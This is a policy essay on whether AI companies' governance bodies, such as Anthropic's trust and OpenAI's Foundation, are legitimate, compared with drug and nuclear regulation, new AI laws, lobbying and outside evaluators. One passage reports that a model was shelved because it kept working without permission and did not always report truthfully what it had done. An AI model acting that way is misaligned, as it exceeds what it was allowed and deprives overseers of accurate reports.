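An oversight body that seldom overrules anyone may be working well or may be approving everything, and the public can't tell which. If OpenAI's managers know that the committee will reject an unsafe model, they may improve the model before they ask for approval, so the committee seldom has to reject one.

A short record is weak evidence of whether a committee is effective. Suppose an effective committee would openly block one release in 20, while a useless committee would block none. The effective committee would still block none of five releases about 77% of the time. Someone who began by thinking the two kinds of committee equally likely should, after five releases with no block, put the chance that this one is useless at only 56%. A hundred releases with no block would be much stronger evidence, because an effective committee would almost certainly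 have blocked at least one.

That calculation assumes that the public finds out when the committee blocks something. If every objection stays confidential, an effective committee and a useless one produce the same public record, no matter how many releases there are. Outsiders then have to rely on their opinion of the members' characters or on leaks from people who may have their own reasons to talk.

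Guardians have good reasons for some secrecy. Managers may speak more frankly in private, details of a model's weaknesses could help attackers, and news of an objection could move a listed company's share price. But these reasons don't require permanent secrecy. Once a year, the trust and the committee could publish how many releases they reviewed, how often they asked for changes or a delay, and whether the company complied. They could leave out technical details and wait to report on a disputed model until it was no longer commercially sensitive. Although the public still could not remove the guardians, it could judge whether they were using their power.

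## Are AI companies less legitimate than ordinary companies?

Few people think a supermarket chain is illegitimate because the public didn't elect its directors, even in a small town where it sells most of the food. Almost every large company has an unelected board, so critics of OpenAI and Anthropic need to explain what is worse about theirs. There are three main positions:

- AI companies are less legitimate than others, because they could do vast and irreversible harm, say so themselves, need no licence and claim to act for humanity.
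- AI companies are no different, because no company's board has a public mandate. The fault lies with legislatures that have not written the rules.
- OpenAI and Anthropic are more legitimate than their rivals, because a nonprofit or a trust can restrain them.

Choosing between these positions depends on why people accept the supermarket's power in the first place.

### Why people accept ordinary companies

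The simplest defence of a company is that everyone who deals with it has agreed to. Staff accept jobs, customers buy products and investors choose their shares. In a 1972 article, the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued that an employer has no more authority over a typist than a shopper has over a grocer. The employer can tell the typist which letter to type, just as the shopper can tell the grocer which brand of tuna to hand over. If either is disappointed, they can only go elsewhere or sue.

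This defence works well for a supermarket with competitors nearby, and it covers most of what OpenAI does for paying customers. It doesn't cover a hospital whose records are stolen by a hacker using an AI model, because the hospital never agreed to anything. But ordinary companies harm strangers too, as when a delivery lorry hits a pedestrian, and consent doesn't excuse them either.

Another defence is that shareholders own the company and may therefore choose who runs it, much as a homeowner may choose a builder. This explains why customers don't get to pick the directors, but it does little to justify harm to outsiders, since owning a house doesn't entitle anyone to flood the house next door.

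The best defence of the supermarket is that its directors don't need a mandate from the town, because they work within legal limits set by elected lawmakers. Inspectors can close it if the food is unsafe, competition authorities can stop it from buying its last local rival, and a customer with food poisoning can sue.

### Companies as a kind of government

The political scientist David Ciepley argues that corporations are neither purely private nor part of the state, and calls them "franchise governments". In *Beyond Public and Private*, he argues that a corporation's members can't create it by contract alone, because the government grants both its legal personality and its managers' authority within it. But private people organise and finance it. In a passage reprinted by Washington Monthly, he describes corporations as "hierarchical, semi-cooperative, and organized through authority relations".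 Alchian and Demsetz, by contrast, compare an employer's relationship with an employee to a customer's relationship with a grocer.

Ciepley's view also weakens the defence based on ownership. He argues in *Privatizing Sovereignty, Socializing Property* that most of the means of production belong to corporations, not to human beings. Someone who buys a share in Anthropic owns the share, but not Claude or the company's servers.

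Limited liability can leave outsiders bearing a company's losses. Anthropic's market value reached about $2 trillion on its first day of trading, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. If a company of that size caused $3 trillion of damage, its shareholders could lose everything they had invested, but victims ordinarily couldn't claim the rest from the shareholders' savings. A bank that lends to the company accepts this risk and can charge for it. A hospital harmed by the company never accepted the risk, and only a legislature, not a contract among shareholders, could have imposed it.

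If the public grants these privileges, it has a good claim to attach conditions to them. That is a reason to regulate all corporations, including supermarkets, so Ciepley's theory does not by itself make AI companies less legitimate than others. American states let almost anyone incorporate by filing papers and paying a fee, so a Delaware charter doesn't imply that an official thought the business was a good idea.

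In her 2017 book *Private Government*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues that government exists wherever some people can give others orders and punish them for disobeying. She calls it private when those who take the orders have no right to a say in how it works, and she argues that most American workplaces fit this description. One of her examples is Apple, which searched its shop workers' bags and did not pay them for the time they spent waiting. Some people reply that unhappy workers can resign, but Anderson answers that Mussolini was still a dictator even though Italians could emigrate.

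Anderson's complaint applies better to a warehouse than to a frontier AI company. OpenAI's employees reversed their board's most important decision in 2023 by threatening to leave, which warehouse workers could rarely do. Anderson wants workers to have a formal voice. In Germany, for example, employees fill half the seats on the supervisory boards of companies with more than 2,000 staff. A similar rule at OpenAI would give more power to well-paid people who already have a lot of it, many of whom own shares. They might use it to argue for safety, as some employees have, but they would not represent the hospital.

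### A drug, a reactor and a frontier model

Drug companies show why the law can matter more than the board. Pfizer's directors have no public mandate and a bad drug could kill thousands of people, but in the US the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes the final decision on whether a drug is safe enough to sell. Congress wrote the standard the FDA applies, and the Senate must confirm the agency's head.

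Before Pfizer can test a new drug on people, it must send its plans to the FDA, which has 30 days to stop the trial. An ethics committee that includes at least one member from outside the institution must also approve the trial, and each volunteer must give informed consent. Pfizer then has to show the FDA that the drug is safe and works.

A nuclear reactor is a closer comparison because it endangers neighbours who may not use its electricity. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose five members also need Senate confirmation, must license both the construction and the operation of a commercial reactor. The Atomic Energy Act lets anyone whose interests the decision may affect request a hearing. This is a modest form of the all-affected principle, since neighbours can object but not vote. Hearings are also hard to get, because objectors must show how the plant would affect them and raise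 a specific dispute, and the commission rejects many requests.

| Stage | New drug | Nuclear reactor | Frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first risky step | The FDA can block human trials, and an ethics committee and the volunteers must agree | The NRC must license construction | Only the company has to agree |
| Before sale or operation | The FDA must approve | The NRC must license operation | Only the company has to agree |
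| When individuals face the risk | The patient agrees, usually on a doctor's advice | Neighbours do not have to agree, but can request a hearing | Customers choose to use it, but other people have no say |
| Afterwards | The FDA can withdraw approval | The NRC can suspend or revoke the licence | The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU, and courts can hear lawsuits |

Reactors also have the insurance system that AI lacks. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires operators to buy private insurance and, after a serious accident, to pay into a shared fund. It also caps their total liability. People near a reactor may think the cap is too low, but elected representatives decided how much of the risk those people would bear and can change that decision.

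Drug companies once had the freedom that AI companies have now. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company dissolved an antibacterial medicine in diethylene glycol, a poison chemically related to antifreeze. More than 100 people died, many of them children. No federal law required the company to test the product for safety. The FDA could seize it mainly because it was called "Elixir Sulfanilamide" but contained no alcohol, as an elixir was supposed to. In 1938 Congress required drug makers to show that new medicines were safe before selling them.

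Like Massengill's managers, Pfizer's have no public mandate, but the law governing drug companies has changed. This is good evidence that AI companies are no different in kind from ordinary companies and that the problem is missing legislation. The chemical industry has had a similar gap in its regulation. When Congress passed its main law on industrial chemicals in 1976, it let about 62,000 existing substances stay on the market without requiring new safety tests.

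Missing legislation doesn't excuse a company. Massengill could legally sell an untested medicine, but that didn't give it the right to poison its customers. Until lawmakers act, a company decides how much danger strangers will face, a decision that an ordinary company in a well-regulated industry doesn't get to make. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra was therefore less legitimate than Pfizer's launch of an approved drug, even if OpenAI's directors were wiser and tested their product more carefully.

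The comparison doesn't prove that AI needs an agency just like the FDA. A drug has a fixed chemical formula and a stated use, so the agency can judge whether it works for that use and what side effects it has. A general-purpose model has no complete list of uses, and its maker may change it every few weeks. Requiring approval can also do harm, because patients may die waiting for a drug that works. Critics blame the NRC for some of the cost of building American reactors, though poor project management has also raised costs and cheap gas has made reactors less competitive. Voters can at least argue about whether these agencies are too strict and elect people who will change them.

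### Who has the last word at five AI companies

Other AI developers are a fairer comparison for OpenAI and Anthropic than Pfizer is, because they operate under much the same laws. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the co-founders of Google, hold shares that carry ten votes each in its parent company, Alphabet, which also owns Google DeepMind. Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) reports that Page has 27.4% of the votes and Brin has 25.3%. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes, according to ICCR (2026), a coalition of investors that includes many religious groups. PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* puts his share of the stock at only about 13%.

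Elon Musk's control is tighter still. SpaceX bought his AI company, xAI, before listing its own shares in 2026. Musk held 85.1% of SpaceX's votes before the listing, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). JBizNews' *Going Public, Staying in Command* (2026) reported that an amended filing put his share after the listing at more than 82%. His class of shares also elects a majority of the board regardless of the overall vote, according to Fortune (2026). A later Fortune article (2026) described a letter in which overseers of investment funds complained that only this class can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director, so he would have to vote against himself to be removed.

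OpenAI confidentially filed a draft prospectus in June 2026 but had not decided when to list (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). By November, a listing before 2027 looked unlikely (Asianet Newsable, *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*). OpenAI has therefore not published the kind of breakdown of its general votes that the listed companies have.

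| Company | Largest share of general votes | Who chooses the board | Mission guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | Page 27.4%, Brin 25.3% (April 2026) | Shareholders, so Page and Brin if they agree | None |
| Meta | Zuckerberg, about 61% (April 2026) | Shareholders, so Zuckerberg | None |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Musk, more than 82% (June 2026 filing) | Musk | None |
| OpenAI | No published figure | The OpenAI Foundation | The OpenAI Foundation |
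| Anthropic | Founder LLC, 50.1% (November 2026) | The trust chooses a majority, and the founders can decide the rest | The Long-Term Benefit Trust |

Founder control is increasingly common outside AI too. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures from Jay Ritter showing that 41% of companies that listed in the US in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Lichtenberg also compares Anthropic with the New York Times, where a family trust controls the shares that elect most of the directors. The newspaper's readers have no vote, but many are probably glad that a hedge fund couldn't buy enough shares to replace the board.

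Ordinary shareholders want more power than they have. At Alphabet's annual meeting in June 2026, a proposal to give every share one vote received only 31.1% support. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) estimates that about 96% of the votes from other shares backed it, assuming that all the shares carrying ten votes each sided with the board. A similar proposal at Meta won 26.5%, according to *Meta AGM Results*. If Zuckerberg cast all his votes against it, at least two-thirds of the other votes cast were in favour.

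But shareholders showed much less interest in supervising AI. At the same Alphabet meeting, a Canadian church pension plan proposed that the board add AI oversight to its audit committee's written duties. The proposal received 3.7% of the votes, or an estimated 11.5% excluding shares that carry ten votes each. A proposal for a report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation did better, at an estimated 28.6%. Some investors may have disliked the details, or thought the risk committee Alphabet created in October 2025 was enough. But both proposals would apparently have failed even if Page and Brin had given up their extra votes, so making an AI company more accountable to shareholders doesn't necessarily make it more careful with everyone else.

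### Whether a guardian makes a company more legitimate

The table supports part of the case for OpenAI and Anthropic. If Zuckerberg wanted to release a dangerous model, Meta's directors could object, but he has the votes to replace them. At Anthropic, directors the founders did not elect could dismiss the chief executive, and at OpenAI, a Foundation committee could halt such a release.

How much safety this adds depends on the guardian's independence. Suppose a chief executive would mistakenly release one dangerous model in ten, and a guardian with its own sources of information would catch half of these. The chance that a dangerous model is released then falls from 10% to 5%. If the guardian believes whatever the chief executive says, the chance stays close to 10%.

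Even the better result would improve only what Scharpf calls output legitimacy. People outside the company would be safer but would have no more control over it. The OpenAI Foundation at least answers to elected attorneys general, but Anthropic's claim to be more legitimate than Meta depends almost entirely on whether its trustees make better decisions more likely.

Guardians also depend on founders who want them and can insist on them. DeepMind's founders wanted something similar, but they had already sold the company to Google in 2014. Google agreed to set up an ethics board but never revealed who sat on it. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind's leaders had spent years negotiating for more independence. One of their ideas was a legal structure used by nonprofits, because they thought a single company should not control such powerful AI. Google ended the talks that spring.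 It was in a strong position to refuse because it owned DeepMind and had covered its losses, including £477 million in 2019 alone.

Independence would have protected DeepMind from Google's commercial interests but would not have given it a public mandate. DeepMind's leaders or an ethics board would presumably have made the decisions that Google makes now. Voters would have had no more say over those leaders or board members than they have over Anthropic's trustees.

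Other founders were free to appoint a guardian and chose not to. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Sam Altman, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. The company said its business model would protect safety from short-term commercial pressure, but it did not give an outside body power over its founders. Mira Murati's company, Thinking Machines Lab, became a public benefit corporation. In 2025 The Information, a technology news site, reported that her vote on its board could outweigh those of all the other directors combined. Sutskever and Murati had both seen OpenAI's directors nearly destroy the company, and may have concluded that it was safer to keep control themselves.

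OpenAI's structure was only partly a choice. The company had started as a charity, which limited what it could become once it needed investors. Jesse Fried told Gioino that nobody ever looked at the structure and thought it was the best possible design. Anthropic's founders could have picked any structure. Whether an AI company has a guardian therefore depends on its history and its founders' preferences, and has little to do with how dangerous its models are. Three of the five companies in the table don't have a guardian, so the public cannot rely on guardians to restrain the industry.

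These companies also depend on one another. Axios reported that SpaceX's listing documents described a contract to supply Anthropic with computing power for $1.25 billion a month. Anthropic, which has a guardian, was thus paying about $15 billion a year to SpaceX, whose chief executive no one else could remove.

### Whether claiming to serve humanity raises the standard

On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Dario Amodei said the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe and would remain under human control. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he added. Many people would welcome resistance to business pressure, but the promise to resist political pressure is more awkward, because it could apply to a legislature that wants stricter rules as well as to a politician who demands a reckless release.

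In a 1970 essay, the economist Milton Friedman argued that an executive who spends a company's money on social goals is in effect taxing its shareholders, customers or staff and deciding how to use the proceeds. Taxing and spending are a government's job, he reasoned, so the executive becomes an unelected public official. His argument suggests that a company with a social mission, such as Anthropic, has a bigger democratic problem than one that simply tries to make money within the law.

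Anthropic has a good answer to Friedman's objection on behalf of investors. Friedman made an exception for corporations set up for a charitable purpose, such as a hospital or a school, because their managers are doing what the founders intended. Anthropic isn't a charity, but its investors knew about the mission when they bought their shares. Friedman also assumed that the rules of society would limit what a profit-seeking company could do. Where those rules are missing, a company that pursues only profit can do much more harm to outsiders than one that gives up some of its profit.

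A claim to act for other people still raises the question of whether they agreed. The political theorist Michael Saward has written about the singer Bono, who said that he represented many Africans who had no voice and had not asked him to. "It's cheeky but I hope they're glad I do," Bono said. Some of them probably were glad, but those who weren't had no way to replace him.

Whether an organization needs permission depends on what it does. A soup kitchen can feed hungry people without holding a vote. If it tells the city council what hungry people want, it should have asked them first. If it decides which streets get clean water, it needs public authority, however generous its motives. Releasing a model that could help intruders break into hospitals is most like deciding who gets clean water. Meta would need public authority to do that as much as Anthropic would, whatever either company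 has said about humanity.

The claim does oblige a company to keep its word. Donors gave OpenAI money because of its mission, and both companies have attracted staff who might not have worked for an ordinary business. Those people have a legitimate complaint if the mission turns out to be advertising. The public does too, if legislators leave a company alone because they believe what it says about safety.

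Holding companies only to their promises can lead them to promise less and take less care. If inspectors visited only restaurants that advertise a nut-free kitchen, some owners would take down the sign and stop being careful, leaving customers with allergies worse off. Inspectors should check that every restaurant is clean, and then check whether those with the sign are telling the truth.

xAI began in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, with a legal commitment to a public purpose. CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI had dropped that status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its own mission. The status had imposed few enforceable duties, and xAI might have dropped it for reasons unrelated to how critics would judge the company. But if critics judged companies only by their promises, xAI would have become more legitimate by promising less. A licensing rule based on what a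 model can do would apply to xAI in the same way whatever its charter said.

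## The defence that these bodies are interim safeguards

No American law in force in December 2026 required a company to get a licence before releasing a frontier model. The best argument for OpenAI's Foundation and Anthropic's trust rests on this lack of regulation. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it wrote that the laws and norms that restrain other industries with large effects on outsiders "have yet to catch up with AI". Morley and colleagues, the lawyers who drafted the arrangement, gave the same reason. On this view, the trustees don't need a public mandate because they are only serving until somebody with a mandate takes over.

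The defence has four premises:

1. Adequate law does not yet exist.
2. Until it does, a guardian decides better than investors would alone.
3. The companies will give up these decisions when the law arrives.
4. The guardians do not delay that law.

A guardian could be useful today and still not be an interim safeguard, if it refuses to make way for the law or delays it. A driver who gets out to direct traffic around a crash helps everyone, but he needs a better justification if he is still there a month later and has told the police not to come.

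### When a flawed body deserves support

A philosopher and a political scientist, Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, asked when bodies such as the World Trade Organization have the right to make rules although no world electorate chose them. They didn't require such a body to be democratic, because the world has no common public or political structure through which everyone could control it. Nor did they require it to be fully just. People disagree about what justice demands, and they need working institutions to make any progress towards it. Buchanan and Keohane proposed three tests instead:

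- **Minimal moral acceptability:** the body does not persist in serious injustices, above all violations of basic human rights.
- **Comparative benefit:** it provides something that people could not otherwise get, and no feasible alternative would do much better without excessive costs of changing over.
- **Integrity:** its conduct does not differ grossly from its own procedures and goals.

A body's claim to support grows with the number of tests it passes and how well it passes them. It may fail one or two and still deserve support if there is no acceptable alternative, doing without it would be bad enough, and it is able and willing to correct the fault. People should then try to reform it rather than reject it outright. Defenders of Anthropic's trust want to make a very similar argument.

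Buchanan and Keohane also presume that a global body is illegitimate unless democratic states continue to consent to it, a condition that an AI company's guardians will find harder to meet. No state has consented to Anthropic's trust, beyond permitting trusts in general. In a later lecture, Keohane adapted the standards to places that lack both strong government and a genuine democratic public. This makes it more reasonable to apply them to private bodies in a thinly regulated field, but it doesn't remove the problem that no state has consented to this trust in particular.

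The other condition is openness. Outsiders need enough information to judge whether a body passes the tests, and a way to challenge both what it does and whom it answers to. Buchanan and Keohane compare a secretive institution to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic inspect the car. The buyer may reasonably assume the car is bad. Anthropic's trust does poorly on this condition because it has not published its votes or advice.

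Defenders also make the test of comparative benefit too easy by comparing a guardian with unrestrained investors. Buchanan and Keohane would compare it with the best arrangement that people could adopt without undue burden. In 2021, when Anthropic's founders wrote the first version of the trust into their agreement with investors, no country had a law on frontier models. By the end of 2026 there were several, so the same trust had to be compared with stronger alternatives.

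### What the law already decides

The European Union's AI Act is the most powerful of these laws. It requires makers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, among other duties, and the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, test models itself, order companies to restrict or withdraw them, and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Anthropic's revenue in the twelve months to September 2026 was $35 billion, according to thezvi, and 3% of that is a little over $1 billion. The maximum penalty under California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, is $1 million per violation.

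SB 53 requires the developers it covers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, but does not take effect until January 1, 2027. The version that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would also have taken some release decisions away from companies by banning the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban before the law took effect.

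Illinois and California have begun to regulate how companies' safety work is checked. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that Illinois requires safety audits and that new California laws create a process for validating AI auditors. California's SB 813 grew out of a 2025 proposal to let developers seek voluntary certification from a state-approved private body.

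| Law | Status in December 2026 | What the company no longer decides alone | What it still decides under its own safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Commission has had enforcement powers since August | Whether to assess and reduce large-scale risks, whether to report serious incidents, and whether a model stays on the EU market | How much risk to accept when it first releases a model |
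| California SB 53 | In force since January | Whether to publish a framework, follow it and report critical incidents | Danger thresholds, safeguards and release |
| California SB 813 | Signed in autumn 2026 | Who counts as a validated auditor | Danger thresholds, safeguards and release |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Whether to publish a safety plan and report incidents | Danger thresholds, safeguards and release |
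| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | Whether to undergo safety audits | Danger thresholds, safeguards and release |

Defenders can therefore no longer say that there is no law. They can still say that the law doesn't settle how much danger a company may expose outsiders to when it releases a model, which is the decision that matters most to those outsiders. This is true in the United States, but in the EU it is true only until the Commission intervenes, and by then the model may already have done harm, such as helping someone hack into a hospital's computer systems.

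Federal rules don't fill the gap. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order to set up a voluntary system for companies to let the government examine advanced models before release. The order provides for a month of early access, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The details were confidential, and in a September 9 letter posted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework for these reviews. A secret review might catch a dangerous model, but voters can't judge the standard officials applied.

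### Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause

It is hard to test whether guardians decide better than investors, because the guardians publish so little about what they have done. A change to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy offers some evidence. The original 2023 policy committed the company to pause training more powerful models if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place. The third version, from February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic would no longer hold back by itself unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

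Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, told TIME that the company wouldn't help anyone by stopping training models while its competitors carried on. The argument is plausible. If Anthropic paused for six months and a less careful company with an equally good model did not, a hospital would face the same danger from a different supplier, and Anthropic would have less money and influence with which to argue for caution.

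But if Kaplan is right, a guardian at one company can't protect the public from the danger that most requires one. The trustees could choose excellent directors who would still conclude, whenever a pause meant a large sacrifice, that a competitor would make it pointless. Only a rule that applied to all the competitors would change their reasoning. OpenAI complicates this a little, because it suspended part of its training for two weeks in August 2026 while competitors kept going, but two weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than six months.

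Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy required the board to consult the trust before approving any changes. The public does not know what the trustees said about the change that removed the company's clearest promise to put safety ahead of growth. They may have agreed to it and so helped to remove the promise, or they may have objected and failed to stop it. Neither possibility shows that investors would have done better. A company run only for its investors might never have made the promise, or might have dropped it without publishing a detailed policy to replace it.

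Anthropic announced and explained the new policy, so the change probably passes Buchanan and Keohane's integrity test, which a body fails if it shows a pattern of gross differences between what it says and what it does. But the change makes Anthropic's next promise harder to rely on, because the company has shown that it will revise a promise once keeping it becomes too burdensome. Outsiders who rely on an AI company's safety framework are in the position of Majone's water company, which won't build a reservoir if the government can later break its word about prices.

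SB 53 was already in force, but it would not have prevented this, because it lets a developer change its published framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This informs the public but does not stop a developer from weakening its safeguards.

### What two former guardians concluded

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman, wrote in The Economist in May 2024 that if any company could have governed itself while developing advanced AI safely, it would have been OpenAI. They had thought its structure might work, but their experience persuaded them that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives." They urged governments to start building effective regulation immediately and independently of the leading AI companies.

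Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back, replied in the same magazine. They rejected Toner and McCauley's account and cited WilmerHale's finding that concerns about product safety had not led to Altman's dismissal. Both pairs had an interest in the outcome. Taylor and Summers were defending the company they now oversaw. Toner and McCauley had lost their seats and may have preferred to blame the structure rather than their own tactics.

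Toner and McCauley's conclusion also rests on one company, and on a crisis that better preparation might have averted. It still carries some weight because they gave up on the idea after years of trying to make it work from the inside. But the word "reliably" qualifies their conclusion, and a guardian that fails in half of all emergencies may still be better than none. A defender can therefore accept everything they wrote and still claim that guardians improve on investors, but can't tell a legislature that guardians make the law less urgent.

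### Whether anything makes these bodies temporary

Temporary arrangements usually have a specified end. Emergency powers expire on a set date unless a parliament renews them, and a caretaker manager leaves when the new one starts. If Anthropic's trust were a stopgap, one would expect a clause that reduced or ended its powers once a suitable law took effect.

In 2023, neither Anthropic nor Morley and colleagues described a clause that would make the trust give way to new legislation. The amendment procedures they set out depend on agreement among trustees, directors and shareholders, and new legislation triggers none of them. The drafters knew how to write triggers, because they tied the growth of the trust's power to dates and fundraising. They also made the trust harder to override as the technology became more powerful, which suits a permanent safeguard better than an interim one. The founders'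 control is not tied to action by Congress either. It lapses once enough of them have left, as KSL reported.

OpenAI's arrangement has no known expiry either. The main terms it agreed with Delaware and California in 2025 let the Foundation's board give up its special shares by choice, but they don't tie that choice to a new AI law. The full text of Anthropic's trust agreement, which outsiders may not have seen, could contain an expiry clause, but Anthropic would have had good reason to mention it, since it would answer one of the main criticisms of the trust.

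Such a clause probably would not help the public. If the trust disappeared when a licensing law took effect, the present rules for the other board seats would let shareholders elect its four directors, with the founders holding just over half the votes. A nuclear plant keeps its internal safety staff after the government licenses it, and neighbours would be foolish to ask it to dismiss them. The companies can yield to the law without abolishing these bodies, by accepting that a public authority will make the final decision on how much risk is too much.

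Anthropic's draft of a federal law shows how much of that decision the company is prepared to hand over. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, reports that Anthropic shared the draft with members of Congress after publishing a framework in June. Under that framework, the rules would apply only to developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. These companies would have to test for serious risks, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. Outside evaluators registered with the department would review each developer regularly and have 72 hours to report an imminent danger.

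These concessions would turn several of Anthropic's voluntary practices into legal duties, but the power to stop a model is much narrower. The government could block a model only if a disaster was foreseeable in the near term, with damage above $1 billion or more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Department of Commerce would be the only federal agency able to suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington.

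OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model sometimes kept working without permission and did not always report truthfully what it had done. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have had to convince a judge that this behaviour made a disaster foreseeable in the near term, and it might well have failed. OpenAI would then have decided for itself, as it did, and the "interim" arrangement would have continued under a law that Anthropic had helped to write.

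There is a respectable argument for involving a judge, because an official who could suspend a model by signing a letter might do it to punish a company that had offended the president, or to help its competitor. Baker Botts also describes the draft as early and private, so Anthropic may accept something stronger. Its refusal of US military demands in 2026 is weak evidence on this, because those demands concerned contract terms, not a general safety law. On present evidence, the companies will probably obey the laws that legislatures pass, while trying to ensure that those laws leave the release decision mostly to them.

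### How much delay would cancel the benefit

A guardian that made its company safer could still leave the public worse off by delaying legislation. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 2% a year with investors alone in charge, 1% with a guardian, and 0.2% under a good law. Suppose also that without a guardian, the law takes effect after three years. For risks this small, adding the yearly figures approximates the total risk over ten years.

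| Arrangement | Years before the law | Risk before the law | Risk after the law | Total over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors alone | 3 | 6% | 1.4% | 7.4% |
| Guardian, no delay | 3 | 3% | 1.4% | 4.4% |
| Guardian, law delayed by two years | 5 | 5% | 1% | 6% |
| Guardian, law delayed by four years | 7 | 7% | 0.6% | 7.6% |

In this example the guardian does more good than harm unless it delays the law by nearly four years. If a weaker guardian cut the yearly risk only from 2% to 1.8%, a five-month delay would cancel the benefit. The defence therefore holds only if the guardians have little effect on legislation, and the less they reduce the risk, the smaller that effect must be.

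### Lobbying and political money

OpenAI and Anthropic each spent roughly $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025. Much larger political donations have gone to groups with opposing aims. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million of their own to Leading the Future, a political group that favours light national rules and opposes many state AI laws. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

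The companies' public positions differ less than these donations suggest. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for a federal approach that would override state AI laws. By June 2026 its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, was saying that safety frameworks should develop "through democratic institutions" (Fortune, 2026). In September the company called for mandatory national rules. Anthropic opposed the ten-year ban on state regulation that the Senate rejected in July 2025, and it endorsed SB 53 before California adopted it. But Anthropic's draft federal bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, the subjects that SB 53 and similar state laws cover.

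A company can sincerely want a law but prefer a mild one. Fifty sets of state reporting rules would be a nuisance for Anthropic, and a single strong federal law might protect the public better than a few state laws. But if Congress adopted a weak national standard that overrode stronger state laws, the public would have less protection than before, even though the bill's supporters could describe it as the long-awaited regulation.

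Others have done more to delay AI laws than either company's guardians. In Utah, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill to make large developers publish safety plans, report incidents within 15 days and let whistleblowers sue. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it then died in the Senate. Fiefia later beat a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote.

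Investors also helped weaken federal oversight, according to a consultant whom PPC Land (2026) cites. Trump had been due to sign the version of his June order with the 90-day review, but postponed it after objections from the industry, including from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser. In May 2026, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law, but he signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

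None of these accounts mentions OpenAI's Foundation or Anthropic's trust. If the guardians delay legislation, they probably do so indirectly, by giving officials who dislike regulation a reason to think the companies have the problem under control.

### Outside evaluators inside Anthropic

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow the rate at which models improve. As a first step, he proposed that each frontier company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Amodei committed Anthropic to this step without waiting for others. According to thezvi's reading of the prospectus,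 Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does.

A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had started work. The company wanted to be "publicly accountable" for its decisions, but argued that it could not publish information that would help attackers or competitors. Evaluators could see that information and share their conclusions.

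Six METR employees received office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can redact narrowly defined kinds of information. METR can say publicly if it thinks Anthropic has redacted too much, without revealing the contents. The six work apart from METR colleagues who have other projects with Anthropic, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

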